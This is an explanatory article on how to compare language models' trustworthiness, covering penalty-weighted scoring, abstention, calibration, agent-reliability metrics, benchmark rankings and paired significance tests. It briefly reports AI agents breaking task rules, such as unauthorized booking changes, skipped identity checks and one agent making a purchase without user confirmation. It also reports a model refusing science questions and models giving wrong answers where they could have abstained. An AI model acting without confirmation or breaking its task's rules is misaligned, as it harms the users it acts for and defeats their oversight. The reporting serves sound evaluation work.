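# How to compare the trustworthiness of language models and explain the result

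## What does it mean for one language model to be more trustworthy than another?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces written answers to written requests. Companies, public bodies and private users choose among dozens of these models, which differ in what they get wrong, how often, and whether they give any sign of it. Comparing their trustworthiness means working out which one people should rely on more for a given job, and how good the evidence for that is. The methods come mostly from statistics and software testing, and draw a little on philosophy.

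Suppose a company wants a model to answer staff questions about its leave policy, such as how many days carry over into the next year. It tests two models on the same 100 questions. (The numbers are invented.) Model A answers all of them and gets 92 right and 8 wrong. Model B gets 86 right and 2 wrong, and refers the employee to the personnel office on the other 12. Someone who counts right answers will pick A, but B will probably appeal more to someone who worries about employees acting on wrong answers, for example by booking a holiday that later has to be cancelled.

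Suppose each right answer earns one point, each referral earns nothing, and each wrong answer loses *c* points. Per 100 questions, A then scores 92 − 8*c* and B scores 86 − 2*c*, so the number of right answers alone doesn't show which model is better. The scores are equal at *c* = 1, and B is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

### Trust, trustworthiness, accuracy and reliability

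Trust is how much the staff actually rely on the assistant, while trustworthiness is how much it deserves to be relied on for a stated task. The two can easily differ. Staff may well prefer Model A because it always has an answer, but eight of those answers are wrong, and the staff's preference is not evidence that the model is trustworthy.

Philosophers often describe trust as a relation with three parts: "A trusts B to do X". *U-Trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2024) leaves out A, the person who trusts, and examines the shorter claim "B is trustworthy to do X". The paper presents this as a simplification, since winning users' trust takes further work in each field. The change turns a question about psychology into one about performance, while still specifying the task X.

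Accuracy, a model's expected success rate on a set of questions, is narrower than trustworthiness. It doesn't measure reliability, which concerns how consistent, robust and predictable a model's behavior is and how much harm its failures can do. Two assistants could each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly but differ in reliability. If one always fails on the same ten, all about parental leave, the company using it can send those questions to a person. If the other fails on a different ten each day, the company can't know which questions to send.

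### What a complete claim contains

The claim that model B is more trustworthy than model A is incomplete without the task, the users, the property being compared, the size of the difference that matters and the conditions of use. Changing any of these can change the result.

Changing only the task can reverse which of two models is more trustworthy. *I-trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2025) showed this with American housing data, using two statistical models (not language models) that estimate how likely a household is to own its home. The first did better on accuracy, Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened) and calibration (the agreement between stated confidence and how often a model is right). But only the second gave an unbiased estimate of the average age of homeowners. A model's probabilities can be correct on average over the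 whole population while being too high for some age groups and too low for others. Those errors cancel in the overall calibration figure but not in the estimate of age.

"Trustworthy" also covers several properties. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) includes interpretability, accountability and algorithmic fairness under the term, and a model can lead on one of these and trail on another. Even within factual knowledge, the leader depends on the measure. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting had the best accuracy, 79%, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it was wrong on about 12% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Artificial Analysis defines that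 rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, so Gemini was wrong on fewer than 4% of the whole set. The hallucination rate is a weak measure on its own because a model can score close to zero by declining to answer nearly every question.

How much harm a mistake does depends on who the users are. A personnel officer will notice a wrong carry-over rule, but a new employee will act on it. How large a difference in error rate matters also depends on the number of questions. If staff ask 5,000 questions a month, one extra wrong answer per 100 comes to 50 a month, which may justify changing supplier, while one extra per 5,000 comes to one a month and almost certainly does not.

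Conditions of use are easy to overlook and can greatly change a model's score. Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, refuses some science questions, and customers can choose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, retry them. With that fallback on, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and ranked second among models tested by the company Vals AI. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Both scores are correct, but the higher one describes Fable 5 combined with Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5 alone.

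For the leave assistant, then, "B is more trustworthy for HR questions" might become:

> When this company's non-specialist staff ask about leave, with the current policy document attached and both models at their default settings, B gives wrong answers at least 3 percentage points less often than A and refers questions to the personnel office at most 20 percentage points more often.

That is clumsier, but somebody can now find out that it is false.

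### The steps of a comparison

The company first chooses its items. An item is one test question or task, here a leave question whose answer someone has checked against the policy. Questions from the personnel office's mailbox are better than ones the project team makes up, because the claim is about what staff ask.

It then collects runs, each of which is one attempt by a model at an item. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run can give a different answer. The number of items and runs varies a good deal between tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions with one run each for AA-Omniscience, and 40 problems with five runs each for another test.

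Grading gives each run a score, such as right, wrong or referred. The grader can be a person or a second language model, called an LLM judge. The judge is given the question, the reply and usually a reference answer. It is cheap and fast, but it makes grading errors.

Summarizing usually means taking an average, and an average from 100 questions only estimates how the model would do on all the questions staff might ask. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so A's error rate of 8 in 100 has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the estimate and its standard error. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of these ranges would contain the true value.

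B's error rate is 6 percentage points lower than A's. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a standard error of about 3.1 points for that gap and a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 12. The claim requires a gap of at least 3 points, so 100 questions are too few to settle it. With 400 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 3 to 9, which is just enough to support the claim. The company should report these intervals along with the exact model versions, the settings, the date, the source of the questions and the grading method, because a reader who lacks any of these cannot tell which product the result describes.

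*Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) identifies four places where trust in a data analysis can break down: between the real-world goal and the available data, between that data and a mathematical problem, between the problem and the algorithm, and between the algorithm and the code. All four can occur in the leave example. The mailbox may hold last year's questions, which predate a change of policy. The average may give a wrong answer about one afternoon off the same weight as a wrong answer about six months of parental leave. The interval formula assumes independent items, but half the questions may be near-copies of each other. A script may count referrals as wrong answers.

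The second of these is probably the hardest to notice, because the arithmetic is correct. Broderick and colleagues give the example of microcredit, small loans in developing countries, where the average effect can be positive even if only a few borrowers gain and some lose. Similarly, B could have the better average even if both of its wrong answers concern part-time staff.

### An early catalogue of methods

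What to measure at the grading step is a large subject of its own. An early attempt to gather the options for language models in one place is Brown (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLMs*, a survey by Nik Bear Brown of Northeastern University. Its list starts with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th word of a text of *N* words. A model that gives every word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. As Brown notes, this does not directly measure whether the text is accurate or coherent. A fluent false sentence about carry-over days can have a very low perplexity.

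The list also includes scores for translation and summarization, tests with deliberately confusing inputs, checks for bias between demographic groups, leaderboards, human evaluation and a hallucination score. Brown says one might compute the hallucination score from the share of answers with false or unsupported content, weighted by how much damage each could do. The weights remain open, and the dispute in the leave example was entirely about weights. Some entries, such as memory use and watts per answer, measure the resources a model uses and have little to do with whether anyone should believe it. Others are techniques for explaining a single output, such as changing a word in the question to see how the answer changes.

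The survey is useful as an inventory. Brown left the worked demonstrations, and the charts for displaying the results, to later papers.

### A strict definition from decision theory

A catalogue of measures does not say which one should decide. Vashistha and Farahi start from the decision instead. They consider yes-or-no choices, such as whether to grant a loan, in which a model *f* gives each case a score and the user says yes above some cut-off. A utility function *U* assigns a value to each combination of decision and outcome. Write $U_f^{(m)}$ for the highest expected utility that anyone can get out of *f* by setting the cut-off well. A model $\tilde f$ is then *U-trustworthy* for a class $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions if

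$$U_f^{(m)} \le U_{\tilde f}^{(m)} \quad \text{for every } U \in \mathcal{U} \text{ and every rival } f.$$

In words, no other model would serve any user in the class better, whatever that user's costs and benefits.

A model can meet this standard even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Vashistha and Farahi proved that it is enough for the model to rank cases in the order of their true probabilities, because the user can adjust the cut-off to compensate for the errors. In their simulation, one model overstated every risk but kept the order, with essentially no loss in performance. Another was well calibrated but ignored one of the three relevant variables, and it performed worse. They therefore recommend choosing models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

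In their test on real data, again about who owns a home, the top model depended on the criterion. Logistic regression had the highest accuracy, a nearest-neighbor method scored highest on a published trust score called NetTrust, and a random forest had the highest AUC. The random forest also had the highest achievable utility, at 0.744 against 0.739 for logistic regression. But each figure has an error of 0.004, so the test is better evidence that the criteria rank models differently than that AUC identified the best model.

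Hardly any real model could pass the full test, which requires doing as well as a model that knows the true probabilities. Nobody knows what score that ideal model would get. In a milder version, one model is better than another if it does at least as well under every utility function in the class. The theorems do not cover free-text answers, but the idea carries over. Even the milder version often ranks neither model above the other. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports results for two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns apply the scoring rule from the leave example.

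| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

With no penalty for errors, o4-mini is ahead, but the order reverses once the penalty *c* passes 2/49, or about 0.04. A class that includes *c* = 0 therefore leaves the two models unordered, even though almost anyone with a practical use in mind would set the penalty above 0.04. More test questions would not help, because the disagreement is about how heavily to penalize errors. At *c* = 1 both models score below zero, which is worse than a program that declines every question, so the more trustworthy of two models may still not be good enough to use.

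Narrowing the range of penalties can make it possible to order two models. Suppose the personnel office cannot set an exact penalty *c* for a wrong answer about leave but is sure that it lies between 2 and 10. At *c* = 2, model B leads by 82 points to 76, and at *c* = 10 it leads by 66 to 12. Both scores fall in a straight line as *c* rises, so B leads everywhere in between, and the office can choose B without agreeing on an exact penalty. If some of its members insisted on *c* = 0.5, where A leads by 88 to 85, the two models would be unordered again.

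## Which measurements show how reliable a model is?

An average score describes all of a model's answers at once, even when it includes a penalty for errors. People who rely on a model also need to know whether it will do the same thing tomorrow, whether a reworded request will throw it off, and whether they will get any warning before it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these properties separately. The group, based at Princeton University, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where regulators ask how a system fails as well as how often. It divides reliability into four dimensions:

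- consistency, or repeatable behavior under the same conditions
- robustness, or stable performance when conditions change
- predictability, or confidence that matches actual success
- safety, or limited harm when something goes wrong

The study tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. It used two benchmarks and 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which need web pages, files and some code. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and edits a database. The study used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

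Each agent attempted every task five times. The group then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with tools that failed at random 20% of the time. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and a second model, GPT-4o, searched the record for broken rules. These tests produced twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The ranges below come from the project's dashboard at Princeton, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

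| Dimension | Metric | What it compares or counts | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | success or failure on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action types | how often each kind of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | the sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with and without tool failures | 0.81–1.00 |
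| | Environment | accuracy with original and altered formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | accuracy with original and reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | confidence on successes and on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | confidence and outcome, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
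| | Harm severity | seriousness of the violations that occurred | 0.39–0.88 |

### Consistency

Suppose Model A always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest, while Model B has a 70% chance of solving any task it gets. Their accuracy is equal. Outcome consistency separates them. If an agent solves a task in a share *s* of its runs, that task scores

$$(2s - 1)^2$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. For Model A the share is always 1 or 0, so every task scores 1 and the average is 1. For Model B every task scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16.

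A's failures are easier to work around, like those of the leave assistant that failed only on parental leave. But B is more useful where somebody can check answers easily, for example by running a program against its tests, because B succeeds at least once in five attempts at a task 99.8% of the time, against 70% for A. Where every attempt must succeed, the better measure is the chance that all five attempts succeed, known as pass^5, which is 17% for B and 70% for A. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 to score one of its tests, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks.

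The figure of 0.16 also requires knowing B's success rate exactly. With five runs per task, some runs agree by luck, which raises B's expected score to 0.16 + 4(0.7)(0.3)/5, or about 0.33. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0. Scores from five runs are therefore not comparable with scores from twenty.

An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect outcome consistency score on that task. The least accurate agent on the dashboard solves 16.7% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest of the fifteen. This is partly because an agent with that accuracy can't score below about 0.44, however erratic it is, while an agent with 50% accuracy can score zero. The metric is therefore not quite independent of accuracy and only makes sense alongside the accuracy figure.

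Readers may also see older consistency scores that are not comparable with current ones. An early draft of the study used a formula that, because of a statistical error, gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. Princeton has since corrected the formula, but the project's definitions page, *Methodology*, still shows the old one.

The other consistency metrics concern how the agent works. One compares how often each type of action occurs across successful runs, and another compares the order of the actions. All fifteen agents score higher on action types than on order, so they tend to pick similar actions but in a different order from run to run. Resource consistency falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more. For a single resource it is exp(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so costs that typically vary by a quarter of their average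 give a score of 0.78.

The group switched off randomness in word choice for the models that allowed it, so randomness can't explain most of this variation. Small differences in how servers carry out the calculations were enough to change results. Ordinary users often leave the randomness on, so they may well see less consistency than the study did.

### Robustness

Each robustness metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones, with a ceiling of 1:

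$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}},\; 1\right)$$

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords its instructions has a prompt robustness of 0.90.

Most agents handled tool failures and format changes well. Rewording requests caused more trouble, even though it is much more common than a server crash. Rabanser and colleagues found larger drops from rewording on GAIA than on τ-bench. They suggest that τ-bench's airline task allows few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading can lead to a different search.

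Because the ratio uses only averages, it can miss real changes in behavior. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its robustness is still a perfect 1. The ratio is also 0.90 whether the success rate falls from 20% to 18% or from 80% to 72%. The scores cover only the disturbances the group tried, which did not include deliberate attacks or larger changes such as a redesigned database.

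### Predictability

Companies can cope with a model that fails fairly often if they can tell which answers to check. Three metrics show whether the model's stated confidence helps identify those answers.

Calibration error sorts tasks into bins by stated confidence and compares confidence with results in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\right|$$

where *B* is the number of bins (ten in the study), $n_b$ is the number of tasks in bin *b* out of *N* in total, $\bar y_b$ is the success rate in that bin and $\bar c_b$ is the average confidence. The calibration metric is 1 − ECE.

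Discrimination asks whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. Take every pair made of one success *i* and one failure *j*:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{c_i = c_j\}}{n_{\text{success}}\; n_{\text{failure}}}$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every success had higher confidence than every failure.

The study subtracts the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better. With an outcome $y_i$ of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the metric is

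$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Models C and D each solve 70 of 100 tasks. C's stated confidence is always 70%, while D's is 60% on the tasks it solves and 50% on the tasks it fails.

| Model | Calibration | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify which 30 answers are wrong. D's confidence percentages are badly inaccurate, but a user who checks every answer below 55% will catch all its errors. Their Brier scores are almost equal, so a buyer couldn't tell from that metric alone which problem a model had.

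The Brier score also rises with accuracy. A model that always states its own success rate *p* scores 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%, although in both cases it can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Overconfidence changes the score far more than this difference in accuracy does. The least accurate agent on the dashboard has a Brier score of 0.43 and would have scored about 0.86 by stating 17% confidence every time.

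Newer models are better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but has stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had confidence ratings that were of some use for choosing which tasks to trust them on. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, has an AUROC of 0.54, so its users can know roughly how often it fails, but its confidence ratings are almost no help in predicting which tasks it will fail.

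Errors in a benchmark also distort these figures. An agent that solves a task with high stated confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent.

Using calibration to make promises has further problems. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) points out that calibration describes groups of answers rather than single ones, and that the binned error depends on the choice of bins and comes out too high when bins hold few items. τ-bench is vulnerable to this because it has only 26 tasks for ten bins.

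Software can try to guarantee a level of accuracy by accepting only answers above a confidence cut-off. One study tested this with models that return probabilities for a list of options, rather than chat models. Cut-offs chosen because they looked good enough on sample data broke the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method that allowed for sampling error kept it in all of them. A 95% guarantee that one model met in English held in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants.

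### Safety

The safety dimension has a narrow meaning here: how often an agent breaks the rules of its task, and how serious the worst violation is. On τ-bench the rules cover unauthorized changes to bookings, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who push for forbidden exceptions. Each task with a violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and the safety score is

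$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times (\text{average severity of violations}).$$

This formula gives a score of 0.99 for either four minor violations or one severe violation in 100 tasks. Few airlines would consider four small procedural slips as bad as sending one customer's data to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score also depends on GPT-4o to detect violations and rate their severity.

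The newest models break rules much less often. The most common violations are wrong charges and refunds. The severity of violations has improved less clearly. On the dashboard, nine of the fifteen agents have a severity score below 0.5, which means that in tasks where they broke a rule, the worst violation was on average more serious than "medium".

### Reliability against accuracy over time

The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, using only the Brier score for predictability. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but this score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their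 predecessors on GAIA. The dashboard has no results for later models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

Four of its agents show how loosely the measures go together:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | AUROC | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
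| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The agent with 50.3% accuracy has both the best prompt robustness and the worst outcome consistency of all fifteen.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. Even weak agents score above 0.8 on robustness, which leaves the average little room to rise. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the error rate falls from 83% to 20%, roughly a factor of four, while the distance from perfect reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.15, roughly a factor of two. Reliability still improves more slowly by this measure, but the difference is smaller than it looks on a chart with both scores on the same axis.

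In *New Paper*, an essay on the early draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list three ways in which they could be wrong. First, their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Second, reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They reply that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents of this kind are on course to reach it. Third, reliability could be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't believe the trend will stay linear, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

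Larger models tend to be better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones are often at least as consistent. The group attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more between runs.

### Equal weights and varied paths

The average weights three dimensions equally, but predictability varies much more across the fifteen agents, from 0.43 to 0.84, than consistency and robustness, which each span only about 0.15. The ranking therefore follows the Brier score more than anything else, and the Brier score rises with accuracy. Someone who cares about a single dimension should ignore the average, because a different agent leads on each of the four.

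Rabanser and colleagues agree that the weights should depend on the use, and they discuss the objection that varied behavior can be harmless or even useful. A brainstorming tool is poor if it produces the same ideas every time, and an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked. But an agent that always works the same way is easier to audit, and an unusual path can be an early sign of trouble. They mention Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

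The action-order score cannot distinguish a harmless detour from a skipped confirmation, so a low score is better treated as a reason to read the agent's logs than as proof of a fault. The compliance metric checks for skipped confirmations directly.

The dispute has little effect on the results. Leaving both action metrics out of the consistency average changes each agent's overall reliability by at most about 0.02.

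### Wrong answers and abstentions

All these metrics treat a task as solved or failed, but a model that answers questions can also say that it doesn't know. Take a new pair of models and 100 questions. Model A gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B gets 65 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 25. A is more accurate, but if we subtract one point for each wrong answer, B scores 55 and A scores 40.

B could be the same model as A with an instruction to hold back when unsure. Answering the other 25 questions would then have added 5 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a success rate of 20%. Those answers would raise B's score only if the penalty for an error were less than a quarter of a point. At exactly a quarter of a point, A and B tie. In general, if the penalty is *c* points, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty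 of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. A model can only follow this rule if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so good abstention depends on discrimination.

AA-Omniscience, the factual benchmark from the previous section, uses a penalty of one point. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. With *r* right, *w* wrong, *p* partly right and *a* unanswered questions, the two main scores are

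$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{r - w}{r + w + p + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{w + p + a}.$$

Penalizing wrong answers changed the ranking at launch. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. GPT-5 answered incorrectly, rather than abstaining, on 81% of the questions it did not get right, which gives a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model with only 16% accuracy, abstained much more often and scored about −6, ahead of GPT-5.

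Newer models score far higher, but their rankings by accuracy and by net score can still differ. At one point in 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, 33 to GPT-5.5's 20. More wrong answers can also cancel out the effect of higher accuracy on the net score. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had raised accuracy to 67.2% from Fable 5's 65.4%. Fable 5.1 also guessed more, so its wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, and the two models tied at a net score of about 43.

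Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67) on version 1.1 of the test, the source of the December 2026 scores in the previous section. But its hallucination rate works out to about 57%, meaning that when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Artificial Analysis warns against reading the lower scores as a decline in the models.

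Neither the hallucination rate nor the net score is safe to use alone. A model that never abstains has a hallucination rate of 100% even if it makes only one mistake in 1,000 questions. A model that always abstains has a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models at launch. In its overall index, Artificial Analysis instead gives up to 10 points for accuracy on this test and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate, so a model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 points.

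## Is the difference between two models larger than chance?

A benchmark score is an estimate, so a gap between two models may be due to chance. The calculation for the two leave assistants in the first section treated their answers as independent, although both models had answered the same 100 questions. Comparing their answers question by question is usually more precise and can change the conclusion.

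In another invented example, models A and B each answer the same 500 items once. A gets 400 right, or 80%, and B gets 380, or 76%. On 100 of the items only one model is right, A on 60 and B on 40.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 380 | 120 | 500 |

### Unpaired and paired standard errors

An unpaired analysis uses only the two totals. The variance of a difference between independent estimates is the sum of their variances, so

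$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500} + \frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{500}} \approx 0.026$$

The gap of 4 points is about 1.5 times this standard error, a ratio called *z*. Researchers usually call a difference significant when *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96, which happens only 5% of the time if two models are equally accurate. This gap is not significant by that standard, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.1 to 9.1 points.

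This analysis allows for a kind of luck that can't have happened. If the models had answered different questions, A might have drawn an easier set. But they answered the same ones, and an item that is hard for both lowers both scores without changing the gap. A paired comparison therefore takes the difference on each item, which is +1 on 60 items, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 400. The average difference is 0.04 and the average squared difference is 100/500 = 0.2. The variance is 0.2 − 0.04² = 0.1984, and

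$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1984}{500}} \approx 0.020$$

Now *z* is 2.0, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points.

The improvement comes from the covariance, which measures how far the two models succeed on the same items:

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B) = 0.1600 + 0.1824 - 2(0.0720) = 0.1984$$

If A's successes were unrelated to B's, the two models would have shared about 304 correct answers instead of 340. The covariance would then be zero, and a paired comparison would be no more precise than an unpaired one.

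Much current practice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic paper that brought these methods from other sciences to language models. Miller recommends pairing wherever possible because it requires no extra runs. Pairing does need item-by-item results, so when a developer publishes only averages, outsiders have to use the weaker unpaired version.

### McNemar's test

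McNemar's test gets to nearly the same place by counting. It ignores the 400 items on which the models did equally well. If A and B are equally accurate, each of the 100 disagreements is like a fair coin toss, and

$$z = \frac{60 - 40}{\sqrt{60 + 40}} = 2.0$$

McNemar's test gives a slightly different result from the paired calculation because it assumes a gap of zero when computing the variance, which makes the variance 0.2 instead of 0.1984. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) showed that the bootstrap, which draws new sets of items at random from the existing ones, also gives practically the same answer.

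A *z* of 2.0 is only just significant at the conventional 5% level. The formula approximates coin tosses with a bell curve and gives a 4.6% chance of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40, but the exact chance is 5.7%. Software differs in which figure it reports. The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), built for comparing models, uses the exact calculation below 25 disagreements and a corrected formula above that, which also gives 5.7% here. When reasonable tests disagree like this, it is sensible to collect more data. Comparing many pairs of models also requires a correction, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

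### Data noise and prediction noise

More data can mean more items or more runs on the same items, and these reduce different kinds of noise. Data noise arises because the test contains these 500 items and not 500 other, equally suitable ones. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same item differently from run to run. If *d* is the difference between A's and B's scores on item *x* in one run, the two parts add up exactly:

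$$\underbrace{\text{Var}(d)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big(\text{E}[d \mid x]\big)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_x\big(\text{Var}[d \mid x]\big)}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

To find the data noise, take each item's average difference over many runs and see how much these averages vary between items. To find the prediction noise, take the variance between runs on each item and average it over the items. A single run per item can't separate the two. Suppose that extra runs of A and B give these figures:

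| Variance per item | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Data noise | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| Prediction noise | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Total | 0.342 | 0.198 |

Pairing removes three quarters of the data noise but none of the prediction noise, because A's random slips on an item have nothing to do with B's. Repeated runs do the opposite. With *K* runs per item, the standard error of the average gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.048 + 0.150/K}{500}}$$

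Five runs reduce the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.25. If A's lead stayed at 4 points, *z* would rise to 3.2 and the choice of test would no longer matter. Without more items, no number of runs can reduce the standard error below about 1 point.

The variance of five-run averages overestimates the data noise because it still contains a fifth of the prediction noise. Here it would give 0.078 instead of 0.048. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, Wang found that failing to subtract the remaining prediction noise made the estimate of data noise wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

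Prediction noise can change a score by several points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models with two control programs and two randomness settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who reports a gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run might therefore not have improved the agent.

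Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not stop the coding agents' scores from varying, as in the previous section's reliability tests, and sometimes they varied more than before. It also lowered one agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so the test no longer measured the agent as people normally use it. Miller gives a mathematical reason not to change the temperature. If a model's chances of success on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs can't reduce data noise.

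### Noise across many pairs of models

A leaderboard usually prints one error bar per model, which cannot be right for every comparison. Two versions of the same model may succeed on nearly the same items, so even a small gap between them is distinguishable from chance, while two unrelated models with the same scores may differ on hundreds of items. Wang computed the paired standard error for every pair of models in each set of results, more than 100,000 pairs. The analysis focuses on pairs whose gap is less than five standard errors, because larger gaps are not in doubt.

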